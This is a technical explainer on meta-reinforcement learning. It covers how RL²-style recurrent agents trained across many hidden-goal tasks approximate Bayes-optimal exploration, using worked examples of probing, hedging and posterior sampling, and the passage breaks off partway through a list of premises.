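# Bayes-adaptive behavior in meta-reinforcement-learning agents trained across many goals

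## Hidden goals and agents that learn within a task

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, acts in an environment and adjusts its behavior to collect more of a numerical signal, called the reward. Ordinarily, the agent gets good at a single task by practicing it for a long time. In meta-reinforcement learning, the agent practices many related tasks so that it can adapt to a new one within a few attempts. In *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023) describe this as a trade-off in which the initial training is slow and needs a lot of data, but the agent then learns new tasks quickly, although its learning is somewhat less general.

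In one simple family of such tasks, only the goal changes from task to task, and the agent cannot observe it. The agent has to earn reward while it is still learning what earns reward. Given the probability of each goal, there is a best way to do this, which is called Bayes-adaptive behavior. For small problems, researchers can compute the best policy exactly and compare a trained agent with it.

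### A corridor with one goal in it

In one example, a corridor has five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. The agent starts in cell 3. At each step it moves one cell left or right, or stays where it is. One of the other four cells is the goal. Each step that ends there earns a reward of 1, and every other step earns 0. The episode ends after two steps, and the agent goes back to cell 3.

This is a small Markov decision process (MDP), which textbooks write as a tuple:

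$$M=(\mathcal S,\mathcal A,R,T,T_0,\gamma,H)$$

Here $\mathcal S$ is the set of states (the five cells) and $\mathcal A$ is the set of actions. The transition function $T(s'\mid s,a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$; in the corridor it is always 0 or 1. $R$ is the reward function, $T_0$ is the distribution of starting states, and $H$ is the horizon, the number of steps in an episode. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. In the corridor $\gamma=1$, so rewards count equally at every step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its return is the discounted sum of the rewards it collects.

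Suppose first that the agent observes the goal. If the goal is cell 2, the agent steps left and stays there, for a return of 2. If the goal is cell 1, it needs both steps to get there, for a return of 1. The two goals on the right give the same returns, so the average over four equally likely goals is 1.5. A goal-conditioned policy, which receives the goal as an input, can achieve this average without memory.

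When the goal is hidden, it still determines the reward, but the agent no longer observes it and has to guess which way to go first. Whichever direction it picks, it earns 2 if the goal is right next to it on that side, 1 if the goal is at that end of the corridor, and 0 if the goal is on the other side. The average is 0.75, and no policy does better in a single episode. In a second episode with the same goal, the agent returns to the goal if it found it the first time, and otherwise goes to the other side, where the goal must be. It averages 1.5 in that episode, the same as an agent that observes the goal. Over both episodes it averages 2.25, compared with 3 for the agent that observes the goal, and the whole difference comes from the first episode.

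The second episode goes well only because the agent remembers the first. *Beyond Markovian* (2025) contains a starker example, a binary tree of depth $d$ with a reward at one of its $2^d$ leaves and an action that returns the agent from any leaf to the root. According to the proof, the best memoryless policy has an expected return of $1/2^d$, the chance of ending at the right leaf. A policy that remembers which leaves were empty and tries the others earns the full reward of 1. But the gap is exponential only if the memoryless policy gets a single descent. If it can also return to the root and guess again at random, it eventually finds the reward, after about twice as many descents on average as the policy with memory.

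Beck and colleagues use a different example, in which the goal lies somewhere on a circle around the starting point. An agent that knows the goal walks straight to it, while an agent that does not know it has to travel around the circumference, which the informed agent never does. Training a goal-conditioned policy and giving it a best guess is therefore not enough, because training must also produce the separate skill of searching. The initial guess may well be the center of the circle, where there were no training goals, so the policy's behavior on that input is undefined.

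### Training one network on many tasks

In 2016 two groups published nearly the same recipe for this: Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, at Berkeley and OpenAI, and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, at DeepMind. Later authors usually refer to both as RL². The agent is a recurrent neural network, one whose internal activations carry over from each step to the next and so serve as a memory. Meta-training runs as a loop:

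1. Draw a task at random. In the corridor, this means drawing a goal from the goal distribution, the probabilities with which goals occur. The network does not get to see the draw.
2. Clear the network's memory.
3. At each step, feed the network the current state along with its previous action, the reward that followed and (in the version of Duan and colleagues) a flag that marks the end of an episode. The network updates its memory and puts out probabilities for the next action.
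4. When an episode ends, return the agent to the start. Keep the goal, and keep the memory.
5. After the last episode on this task, adjust the network's weights so as to raise the total reward over all the episodes together. Then draw a new task.

The agent learns in two ways, at different speeds. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm changes the weights slowly, over thousands of tasks. The activations change at every step and hold what the agent has learned about the current task. After meta-training, the experimenters freeze the weights, so any improvement on a new task has to come from changes in the activations.

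The network needs the reward as an input to infer a goal that is revealed only through reward. When Wang and colleagues removed that input, their agent fell to chance on every bandit task (a repeated choice among slot machines with unknown payout rates). The memory must persist between episodes so that the agent can use what it learned on its first trip down the corridor during the second. Clearing the memory between tasks keeps the agent from carrying over the previous task's goal. Because the training signal is the total reward over all episodes, a first trip that finds nothing can still get credit for ruling out half the corridor, through the reward earned on the second trip.

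Duan and colleagues also tested the method on a randomly generated maze that the agent sees through a camera view. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the target, and penalties of 0.001 for hitting a wall and 0.04 for each time step. The maze and the target stay fixed for several episodes, so the best strategy is to explore efficiently in the first episode and, once the agent has found the target, go straight there in the following ones.

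Duan and colleagues use "trial" for the agent's whole time on one task, which they divide into episodes, while Wang and colleagues call that whole time an "episode".

As Beck and colleagues point out, the method only needs samples from the task distribution. The training loop does not use explicit probabilities of goals or give the network a formula for updating them. Specifying what the network should learn from those samples, however, does require the probabilities.

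### Belief, hyper-state and the Bayes-optimal policy

An agent's belief is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible goals, given what it has seen in the current task. Write $b(g)$ for the probability of goal $g$. Before the first step, the belief equals the goal distribution, which in the corridor gives 1/4 to each of the cells 1, 2, 4 and 5. After each step, Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability of every goal by the probability of the observed reward if that goal were the true one, and then rescales so that the results sum to 1:

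$$b'(g)=\frac{P(r\mid s,a,s',g)\,b(g)}{\sum_{\tilde g}P(r\mid s,a,s',\tilde g)\,b(\tilde g)}$$

Say the agent steps left into cell 2 and receives nothing.

| Goal in cell | Belief before | Chance of reward 0 if the goal is there | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

The products sum to 3/4, and dividing each by 3/4 gives the last column. Cells 4 and 5 have become more likely even though the agent has not visited them. If it then finds cell 1 empty too, cells 4 and 5 each have probability 1/2. A reward of 1 at any point would have identified the goal cell.

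The agent's cell and its belief together make up a hyper-state, $(s,b)$. Two histories that lead to the same hyper-state with the same number of steps left also leave the agent with the same prospects, so a policy that looks at the hyper-state and the clock loses nothing by forgetting the rest. This turns a problem with a hidden goal into an ordinary MDP with more states, the Bayes-adaptive decision process or BAMDP. Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *VariBAD*, a paper on a meta-learning method that maintains an approximate belief, set it out for tasks whose transitions and rewards may both be unknown. If only the goal is hidden, the transition function becomes

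$$T^+(s',b'\mid s,b,a)=T(s'\mid s,a)\sum_r P(r\mid s,a,s',b)\;\mathbb 1\big[b'=U(b,s,a,r,s')\big]$$

The first factor describes the agent's movement through the corridor, as before. $P(r\mid s,a,s',b)$ is the probability of reward $r$ under belief $b$, which is the average of $P(r\mid s,a,s',g)$ over goals, weighted by $b(g)$. $U$ is the Bayes update above, and the indicator $\mathbb 1[\cdot]$ equals 1 when $b'$ is the belief that update produces and 0 otherwise. The belief therefore changes at random only because the reward is uncertain, and once the reward is known, there is exactly one new belief. Stepping left from cell 3 leads with probability 1/4 to "cell 2, goal found" and with probability 3/4 to "cell 2, goal in 1, 4 or 5".

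The reward of the new process is the reward the agent should expect under its belief, where $R_g$ is the reward function that goes with goal $g$:

$$R^+(s,b,a,s')=\sum_g b(g)\,R_g(s,a,s')$$

For the same step left, this is 1/4. The objective is the expected sum of these rewards over all the steps that count:

$$\mathcal J^+(\pi)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H^+-1}\gamma^t\,R^+(s_t,b_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]$$

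The policy $\pi$ picks each action $a_t$, the expectation is over the resulting hyper-states, and $H^+$ is the number of steps that count toward the return. A Bayes-optimal policy maximizes $\mathcal J^+$, which means it has the highest expected return over the goal distribution when the goal is hidden.

The policy is optimal on average over that distribution, but it may do badly on a particular task. In the corridor, for example, it can turn left when the goal is on the right. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, note that its expected return can never exceed that of the best policy for a known model, and can equal it when there is nothing to find out. A trained agent may therefore have learned well even if it earns less than an agent that knew the goal. In the two-episode corridor, its average return should be compared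 with 2.25, the highest possible for an agent that isn't told where the goal is.

### How long the return counts

The choice of $H^+$, the number of steps over which return is counted, changes behavior a good deal. If return counts over $N$ episodes of length $H$ on the same task, then $H^+=N\times H$, and information from the first episode is useful in all the later ones. Zintgraf and colleagues stress that the right balance between exploring and earning reward depends heavily on how much time is left.

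A small change to the corridor shows why. Every step that ends in the starting cell now gives a guaranteed reward of 0.45, and everything else stays the same. In a single two-step episode, staying put earns 0.9. On average, searching the left side earns 0.75, and stepping into cell 2 and returning if it is empty earns 0.84. The best policy is therefore to stay in the starting cell, so the agent never learns where the goal is.

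With two episodes, staying put earns 1.8, or 0.9 per episode. Searching the left side in the first episode still averages only 0.75, but the agent then knows either the goal's location or which side it is on, so it averages 1.5 in the second. The total is 2.25, so the best policy starts searching with its first step. The cell and the belief are the same as with one episode, but the best action differs because more steps remain.

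The agent's behavior also depends on which episodes count toward its objective. Beck and colleagues describe objectives that ignore the return from the first $K$ episodes, so the agent can explore during them without penalty. In the modified corridor, ignoring one episode would remove the penalty for searching. RL² corresponds to $K=0$, so every step counts, including those the agent spends gathering information.

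### Why exact solutions stay small

In principle one can find the Bayes-optimal policy by working backward from the end. Let $V_k(s,b)$ be the highest expected return from hyper-state $(s,b)$ with $k$ steps to go, and set $V_0=0$. Then

$$V_k(s,b)=\max_a\;\mathbb E\big[\,r+\gamma\,V_{k-1}(s',b')\;\big|\;s,b,a\,\big]$$

The value on the right-hand side depends on the new belief $b'$, so the equation accounts for the benefit of gaining information without a separate bonus for curiosity. An action that yields no immediate reward can still be the maximizer if it leads to beliefs that allow enough reward later. When an episode ends, the position resets to the start and the belief carries over.

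For the corridor, this can be done by hand. Only ten different beliefs can arise there, so the five cells give at most fifty hyper-states. The number grows quickly in larger problems. On a five-by-five grid with 24 candidate cells, there are up to $2^{24}$, or about 17 million, sets of cells that the agent may already have ruled out, though it cannot reach all of them because it moves one cell at a time. If the transition probabilities are also unknown, each step can add to the count for any possible next state. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, put the number of reachable hyper-states at $|\mathcal S|^t$ after $t$ steps, which is nearly ten million for five states and ten steps. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Deep, Sparse Sampling* (2019) accordingly calls backward induction feasible only for short horizons. Outside toy problems, the belief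 update itself may be intractable, and often nobody has specified the family of possible tasks in a form that Bayes' rule could use.

Researchers have long known both the solution and the difficulty. In *Dynamic Programming and Adaptive Processes* (1959), Bellman and Kalaba defined a state that combines a physical position with an "information pattern". This combined state is now called the hyper-state. In their worked example, a disturbance occurs with an unknown probability, and the information pattern reduces to counts of how many times it has and has not occurred. They warned that realistic models could not be solved by direct computation. In a survey of later work, van Hee (1978) reports that J. J. Martin's 1967 calculations were very time-consuming even with only two states and two actions. In the 1990s, Duff and Barto's *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems* was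 still seeking ways around what Bellman had called the "problem of the expanding grid". The modern name, Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, comes from *Optimal learning*, Duff's 2002 dissertation on computational procedures for these processes.

Most of the later methods plan approximately while the agent acts. Guez and colleagues, for example, sample possible environments from the current belief and simulate what would happen in each. They prove that the resulting choices approach the Bayes-optimal ones as the number of simulations grows. Posterior sampling needs less computation because it draws one goal from the belief and acts for a while as if it were the true one. RL² does all the heavy computation during meta-training, and afterwards the agent only runs its network forward, with no explicit belief and no planning. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz,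 2026) treats RL² as the first landmark in a line of memory-based learners that leads to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, a large-scale generalist system.

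## What probing, hedging and committing mean

In the five-cell corridor, the agent could find the goal only by walking to where it might be, so every step it took was also the right step for some possible goal. Other environments contain actions that would be pointless for an agent that already knew the goal. Two small examples, one with a sign and one with a junction, show when such actions are useful.

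An agent *commits* when it acts as the best policy for one particular goal would. An agent that heads for the likelier of two goals has committed, even though it is uncertain and may have to turn around later. An agent *probes* when it gives up some reward now for information about the goal that is worth more later. It *hedges* when it takes a position that would not be best if it knew the goal, because several possible goals are easy to reach from there.

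Both examples have two possible goals, A and B. The goal is A with probability $p$, and we label the goals so that $p$ is at least 1/2. The agent receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches the goal, so the best policy reaches the goal in the fewest steps on average.

### A sign that names the goal

A and B lie at opposite ends of a straight path, each 4 steps from the start. An alcove beside the start has a sign showing which one is the goal. Going into the alcove and back takes 2 steps. An agent that skips the sign finds out where the goal is only when it reaches one of the ends.

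Suppose it skips the sign and walks to A. If the goal is there, the trip takes 4 steps. Otherwise the agent has to walk 8 more to reach B, for a total of 12. The average is

$$4p+12(1-p)=12-8p$$

Reading the sign first always takes $2+4=6$ steps. Probing is faster on average when $6<12-8p$, or when $p$ is below 3/4. At even odds, guessing averages 8 steps, so reading the sign saves an average of 2. At $p=0.9$, guessing averages 4.8 steps, so reading the sign adds an average of 1.2.

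Decision theorists would describe the same calculation in terms of the value of information, which is how much the information improves the expected result of the best decision, before subtracting the steps spent getting it. An agent that already knew the goal would need 4 steps, so the information is worth $(12-8p)-4=8(1-p)$ steps. This is the probability of a wrong guess times the 8 extra steps it adds. The agent should check the sign when $8(1-p)$ exceeds the 2 steps that checking takes.

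If the sign is unreliable and shows the right goal with probability $q$, whichever goal that is, it is worth $8(q-p)$ when $q$ is greater than $p$. Otherwise it is worth nothing, because a sign less reliable than the agent's own guess never changes where the agent goes. At even odds, the 2-step detour is worthwhile only if the sign is right more than three quarters of the time. The value never drops below zero, since an agent can always ignore what it reads. *Revelation Control* (2026) describes a more general result as classical in statistical decision theory, namely that finer information is worth at least as much as coarser information. A Bayes-optimal agent therefore turns information down only because of what it would have to give up to get it.

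The idea is much older than meta-reinforcement learning. Feldbaum called it "dual control" in 1960–61. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reinterprets later dual-control algorithms as approximate Bayesian reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Twinning with Twin-Guided Bayesian Policy Search and Replay-Driven Identification* (2026) credits Feldbaum with showing that an optimal decision may sacrifice immediate performance for information that improves later decisions.

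Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, worked through a numerical example in which a controller has two periods to keep a quantity near zero but does not know how strongly the quantity responds to its input. In one version, the controller's best guess is that the input has no effect. Four of the five approximate methods they compared applied an input of zero in the first period, so the controller learned nothing about the response, and their average loss was 24.10. Using simulation, Bar-Shalom and Tse found that the best first input was 1.67, which reduced the average loss to 17.60. In their six other cases, the need for caution outweighed the benefit of probing, because a large input is risky when its effect is uncertain.

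### A junction on the way to both goals

The second example uses a different map, where each goal is 4 steps from the start by its own direct road. A third road leads to a junction 3 steps from the start and 2 from each goal, so this route takes 5 steps. The agent finds out which goal is correct after its third step, whatever it has done. Probing is pointless here because it cannot help the agent find out sooner.

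It can choose where to be when the news comes:

- **On the road to A.** After three steps the agent is 1 step from A. If the goal is A, the total is 4. If it is B, the shortest way is on through A and the junction, which takes $1+2+2=5$ more steps and makes the total 8. The average is $4p+8(1-p)=8-4p$.
- **At the start.** The agent waits for three steps, which also cost 1 each, and then walks 4. The total is 7.
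- **At the junction.** The agent has 2 steps left whichever goal it hears. The total is 5.

Hedging beats committing when $5<8-4p$, which again means $p$ is below 3/4. Waiting is never best, because moving to the junction also keeps both options open and brings the agent closer to both goals.

An agent that walks to A and continues to B if necessary averages $8-4p$ steps with or without the announcement, because its route to B leads through A anyway. An agent that goes to the junction and then tries A would average $9-4p$ steps without the announcement but needs only 5 with it, so the announcement saves it $4(1-p)$ steps on average. Going to the junction first takes 1 extra step. An agent hedges when it accepts a loss like this so that it can use information that will arrive anyway, and it probes when it accepts a loss to get information.

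Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, studied robots in a similar position. A person steers a robot arm toward one of several objects, and the robot has to infer from the steering which object the person wants before it can help. Many earlier systems assisted only after predicting one goal with high confidence. In a feeding task with several bites of food on a plate, one such system helped only 31% of the time and took an average of 29.4 seconds to become confident enough to start. The alternative is to move toward all the bites at once. If the hand is directly between two objects, no movement brings it closer to both, but if it is further back, moving forward does.

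A shared route is not always a hedge. If the shortest routes to A and B began with the same two steps, an agent would take those steps whether or not it knew the goal, so we could not learn from them how it handles uncertainty.

### Why posterior sampling does neither

An agent that knows the goal needs 4 steps in both examples. Whichever goal it is, reading the sign would raise that to 6, and going through the junction would raise it to 5. A goal-conditioned policy that has learned its task well therefore does neither, even with more training.

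Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, always follows a policy that is best for a single goal. It draws that goal from the belief, follows the policy for a while, then updates the belief and draws again.

Let $Q_g(s,a)$ be the total cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting optimally for a known goal $g$. Posterior sampling only takes actions that minimize $Q_g(s,\cdot)$ for some goal $g$ that the belief still allows. At the start of the sign example, stepping toward the known goal has a total cost of 4 and stepping into the alcove has a total cost of 6, whether the goal is A or B. Posterior sampling therefore steps into the alcove with probability zero for any $p$. In the other example, the first step toward the junction has a total cost of 5, compared with 4 for the direct road, again for both goals, so an agent using posterior sampling never hears the announcement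 at the junction.

The table gives the average number of steps, assuming that the agent keeps its first draw until it learns that the draw was wrong. The first draw is wrong with probability $2p(1-p)$.

| Probability of A | Guess A | Read the sign | Posterior sampling, sign example | Take the road to A | Go to the junction | Posterior sampling, junction example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
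| 0.6 | 7.2 | 6 | 7.84 | 5.6 | 5 | 5.92 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 5.5 |
| 0.9 | 4.8 | 6 | 5.44 | 4.4 | 5 | 4.72 |

Except at even odds, posterior sampling does worse than simply choosing the likelier goal, because it sometimes draws the less likely one.

Drawing more often does not help. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) describes a chain of states with a reward at one end, $N$ steps from the start, where the agent does not know which end has the reward. If the agent draws once per episode, it walks to one end and learns where the reward is. If it draws again at every step, it moves back and forth at random and needs about $2^N$ episodes of $N$ steps to find the reward. In the sign example at even odds, drawing at every step would raise the average from 8 steps to 20.

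*Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) gives a version of the sign example without any movement. One of $K$ actions gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. An additional action gives $1/(2\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the number of the winning action. This reward is at most 1/2, so the additional action is never the best one, but the amount identifies the winner. Posterior sampling never takes it and tries the other actions one by one. With ten of them, it misses 4.5 times on average, while taking the revealing action once gives up less than one round's reward. (With only two, guessing is better, since a wrong guess also identifies the winner.) *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) includes a benchmark in which a map shows where several buses go. An agent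 that knows the routes takes the right bus without reading the map, so posterior sampling never reads it, even with an exact belief and perfect policies for every known set of routes.

The result depends on where the sign is. If it were on the path to A, an agent using posterior sampling would read it whenever it sampled A as its goal, without planning to and without taking extra steps.

Javdani and colleagues use a different shortcut, a planning method called QMDP, which can hedge but does not probe. It averages $Q_g(s,a)$ over the belief and picks the action with the lowest average, which in effect assumes that the agent will learn the goal right after its next action. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) points out that such a planner has no reason to gather information, since it expects the uncertainty to disappear anyway. In the sign example, it rates stepping into the alcove at 6 and stepping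 toward A at $6-2p$, so it never reads the sign. In the junction example, it chooses correctly if it plans the first three steps as a single action. If it plans one step at a time, it expects to learn the goal earlier than it will and does not prefer the junction for any $p$ above 1/2.

### Behaviors that look similar

*Random exploration* can also lead an agent into the alcove. In a common training method, the agent takes a random action a small fraction of the time. Some of those actions will be steps into the alcove, but they will be just as frequent if the sign is blank.

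*Curiosity*, seeking information for its own sake, is harder to tell apart from probing because a curious agent also seeks out the sign. Russo and Van Roy show the difference with a shop that can display any selection from $n$ products. The customer picks their favorite of the products on display, and the shop earns 1 if that product is their overall favorite, 1/2 if it is their second favorite, and so on. Displaying everything always earns 1, so the shop doesn't need to learn anything. But suppose its algorithm also receives a bonus of $\lambda$ per unit of information about the customer's full ranking. If $\lambda\log(n-1)$ exceeds 1/2, the algorithm hides the customer's favorite product to find out which one comes second. Beck and colleagues make the same point with a robot cook, which can learn about its kitchen by studying the wall decorations but won't cook any better as a result.

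In *systematic search*, the agent checks the possible goal locations in an efficient order and gains information by trying to reach the goal. *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Zintgraf, Feng and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this with probing in an environment where a treasure is hidden in tall grass next to a mountain. The agent can search the grass, or it can climb the mountain, see the treasure from there and go straight to it. Climbing is probing because an agent that already knew where the treasure was would not climb, whereas a step through the grass is the right step if the treasure lies just ahead.

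In finance, *hedging* means reducing the variance of the result. Going to the junction does this too, because the trip always takes 5 steps, while committing to A takes 4 or 8. At $p=0.8$, committing to A averages 4.8 steps, so an agent that minimizes its average number of steps takes the road to A. An agent that dislikes variance may still prefer the certain 5 steps through the junction, which is hedging in the financial sense but not in the sense used here. The sign appeals to such an agent for the same reason, since that trip always takes 6 steps.

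### A strict test

Evidence of probing or hedging should rule out these alternatives, and a test with two conditions does most of that work. The first condition is that the agent takes an action that no known-goal policy would take in the same state with the same time left. In symbols,

$$a\notin\arg\min_{a'}Q_g(s,a')\quad\text{for every goal } g \text{ with } b(g)>0$$

The comparison must be between actions in the same state, because comparing whole routes would be misleading. No informed agent would follow the winding path of a systematic search, but each step of that path may still head straight for some possible goal. Conversely, an informed agent passes through the junction if it starts one step from A and the goal is B.

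The second condition is that the agent stops taking the action when its payoff disappears. In the sign example, the experimenter can remove the payoff by making the sign blank, revealing the goal at the start, or raising $p$ above 3/4. In the junction example, canceling the announcement is enough, because the route through the junction is then one step longer than the direct road for every $p$. Random exploration and curiosity can satisfy the first condition but fail the second, whereas systematic search satisfies only the second. Dislike of variance can satisfy both at even odds, so it is worth testing the agent just above $p=3/4$, where an agent that minimizes its average number of steps has already stopped taking the action.

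The agent must have some way of knowing that the sign is blank. If every sign during meta-training was accurate, even a Bayes-optimal agent will walk to a blank one, because it has no reason to expect a blank. The experimenter therefore has to train a separate agent with blank signs, or include both kinds in training and mark them visibly. Trained networks also make mistakes, so a single visit to the alcove proves little. The experimenter should compare the agent's rate of visits with that of an agent that is told the goal.

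The test misses some probing. In the corridor where staying put earned 0.45 per step, the agent with two episodes gave up that reward to look for the goal. This was probing by definition, but an agent that knew the goal was on the left would have taken the same first step. An agent may therefore fail the test only because the environment offered no action that would set it apart from agents that know the goal. Passing is still good evidence that an agent handles its uncertainty in a way that no mixture of known-goal policies could.

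### When the best policy does neither

An agent that walks past the sign may be doing exactly the right thing. Let $c$ be the price of the sign or the junction in extra steps, and $R$ the number of extra steps that a wrong commitment costs. In both examples, paying $c$ is worthwhile when

$$c<(1-p)R$$

For the sign, $c=2$ and $R=8$, and for the junction, $c=1$ and $R=4$, so both thresholds are at $p=3/4$. The agent should commit if one goal is much more likely than the other, because $1-p$ is then small. It should also commit if getting the information takes too many steps. Even when the two goals are equally likely, reading the sign saves only 4 steps on average, so the agent should ignore it if the detour takes 5.

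$R$ is small when the agent can reverse a wrong guess in a few steps. If A and B were each 4 steps from the start but only 2 steps from each other, a wrong guess would add 2 steps. Reading the sign would then save at most 1 step on average but take 2 extra steps. In the junction example, if a 2-step link connected the goals, going through the junction would be no better than taking the direct road at even odds, and worse for any higher $p$.

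A deadline changes the calculation again. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal in time and 0 otherwise, with no penalty for steps. With 4 or 5 steps available, an agent that reads the sign arrives too late, while one that guesses A succeeds with probability $p$. With 6 to 11 steps, reading the sign guarantees success, so it is better than guessing unless A is certain. With 12 or more, the agent has time to try both ends, so reading the sign doesn't improve its chances. The junction is useless with 4 steps, best with 5 or 6, and unnecessary with 7 or more, because the agent can then wait at the start.

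*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* has a similar example in which a gambler plays a slot machine with several arms until some friends arrive. If the gambler expects to have fewer plays than there are arms, sticking with the best of the first few arms is better than continuing to try new ones. Beck and colleagues likewise note that an agent with little time to explore may do better to use behavior that works across all its tasks than to adapt to its current task.

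## The argument that meta-training produces Bayes-optimal behavior

Anyone who knows the map and the odds can calculate whether the sign is worth reading, but the training loop of RL² does no such calculation. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) argues that training should still produce the right behavior, because the average return over sampled tasks estimates what a Bayes-optimal policy maximizes.

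### From average return to belief

Suppose the goal is $g$ with probability $P(g)$, and let $J_g(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ on tasks with that goal. Then

$$\sum_g P(g)\,J_g(\pi)\;\approx\;\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}G_n$$

where $G_n$ is the return on the $n$th sampled task. The left side is the expected return over the goal distribution. The right side is a Monte Carlo estimate of it, which means that random draws stand in for the exact sum. If training finds the policy with the highest expected return among all policies that cannot see the goal, that policy is Bayes-optimal by definition.

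The argument so far is close to a tautology. It is less obvious that the policy must also act as if it updated a belief by Bayes' rule, since the network is never given any probabilities. An example with two goals is enough to show why it must.

Let the goal be A with probability $p$ and B otherwise, and let $h$ be a history, meaning everything the agent has done and observed in the current task. The probability that a training task has goal A and produces $h$ is

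$$P(A,h)=p\,L_A(h)\,W(h)$$

$L_A(h)$ is the probability of the observations and rewards in $h$ if the goal is A, given the agent's actions. $W(h)$ is the probability that the policy chose those actions. For goal B the product is $(1-p)\,L_B(h)\,W(h)$, with the same $W(h)$, because a policy that cannot see the goal cannot act on it. Among the training tasks that reach $h$, the share with goal A is therefore

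$$b(A)=\frac{p\,L_A(h)}{p\,L_A(h)+(1-p)\,L_B(h)}$$

$W(h)$ has canceled, and what remains is Bayes' rule. Now let $F_g(h,a)$ be the expected return still to come after action $a$ if the goal is $g$. Over the training tasks that reach $h$, action $a$ earns on average

$$b(A)\,F_A(h,a)+b(B)\,F_B(h,a)$$

A policy that didn't choose the best action by this measure could increase its training return by switching to that action. Ortega and colleagues call the training samples "Bayes-filtered" because the goals appear in the right proportions after each history without anyone computing those proportions.

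The table shows what to expect in 1,000 training tasks from the sign example if $p=0.6$, the sign is right 90% of the time, and the agent reads it in every task.

| Sign shows | Tasks with goal A | Tasks with goal B | Further steps if the agent walks to A first | Further steps if it walks to B first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 540 | 40 | 4.55 | 11.45 |
| B | 60 | 360 | 10.86 | 5.14 |

When the sign shows B, the goal is B in 360 of 420 tasks, or 6/7, which is also the probability Bayes' rule gives. Training makes an action that led to 10.86 further steps on average less likely and one that led to 5.14 more likely, without ever calculating that probability. Training also favors reading the sign in the first place, because reading it and following it takes 6.8 steps on average, including the detour, while guessing A takes 7.2.

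That difference of 0.4 steps is small compared with the random variation between tasks. If each policy runs on 100 separate tasks, the standard error of the comparison is 0.46 steps, which is larger than the difference itself. With 10,000 tasks each, it falls to 0.05. Ortega and colleagues warn that this slow convergence of the Monte Carlo estimate can make meta-training require a great deal of computation.

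### What the memory has to hold

A history gets longer with every step, but a recurrent network has a fixed-size memory. The network only needs to keep a sufficient statistic, a summary that is as useful as the full history for deciding what to do next. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with a network that predicts tosses of a coin of unknown bias. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the probability of heads after $k$ heads in $n$ tosses is $(k+1)/(n+2)$. Only the two counts matter, so heads-tails and tails-heads should lead to the same memory state. When they trained a network with 20 memory cells on sequences of 10 tosses, a two-dimensional plot of its memory closely resembled the predicted lattice of counts. But training does not force the summary to be as small as possible, and networks that start from different random weights can end up with different internal states.

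Statisticians call inference amortized when most of the computation happens in advance, as it does in RL². The networks that *PFN-TS* (Tan, Ng and colleagues, 2026) uses for Thompson sampling work the same way. In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023), predictions got worse on sequences longer than those in training, a limit that an exact implementation of Bayes' rule would not have. The paper describes this decline as a signature of learned amortized inference.

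An agent can act as if it held a belief without explicitly representing one. In the example above, the rule "read the sign, go where it points, and try the other end if that fails" is Bayes-optimal. An agent that follows it has to remember what the sign showed and where it has been, but it doesn't need to compute the probability 6/7. Matching the optimal return therefore does not prove that an agent computes probabilities.

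Nayebi (2026) proves a partial converse in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, showing that an agent that performs well enough on average must distinguish certain histories in its memory. Suppose two histories end in the same observation, and the agent then bets on whether an event will happen. The event has probability 3/4 after one history and 1/4 after the other. An agent whose memory is identical in both cases has to bet the same way in both, so it wins half the time on average, while an agent that remembers the difference could win three quarters of the time.

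The theorem covers only distinctions that the tasks test. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) gives the extreme case in which all states look alike. The best policy may then not depend on the transition probabilities, in which case nobody can recover them from behavior. A single bet also shows only which outcome the agent treats as more likely. An agent that walks to B after reading the sign might assign B a probability of 6/7 or 0.51. To recover that probability, Nayebi compares the same bet with a series of lotteries with known odds.

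### Six premises

The argument needs all of the following.

1. Training scores the return over the goal distribution. If it scores something else, the agent becomes optimal for that instead. In the corridor with the guaranteed reward of 0.45, an agent scored on one episode at a time never searches, even if it always gets a second episode. Adding a novelty bonus, or overrepresenting difficult goals, also changes which policy is best.
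2. The goal is hidden. If something in the observations gives it away, the best policy reads it off and goes straight there. Training then gives the agent no reason to probe or hedge, and it may be lost when the giveaway is gone.
3. The memory holds what the optimal policy needs. Otherwise training can find only the best policy for the memory there is, and that policy may skip the sign for good reason. An agent that forgets the sign on the way out of the alcove gains nothing by reading it.
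4. The network can represent the optimal policy. If it cannot, the agent ends up with an approximation even after perfect training. This gets harder with longer tasks: if no two histories are interchangeable, the number of cases the network must tell apart grows exponentially with their length.
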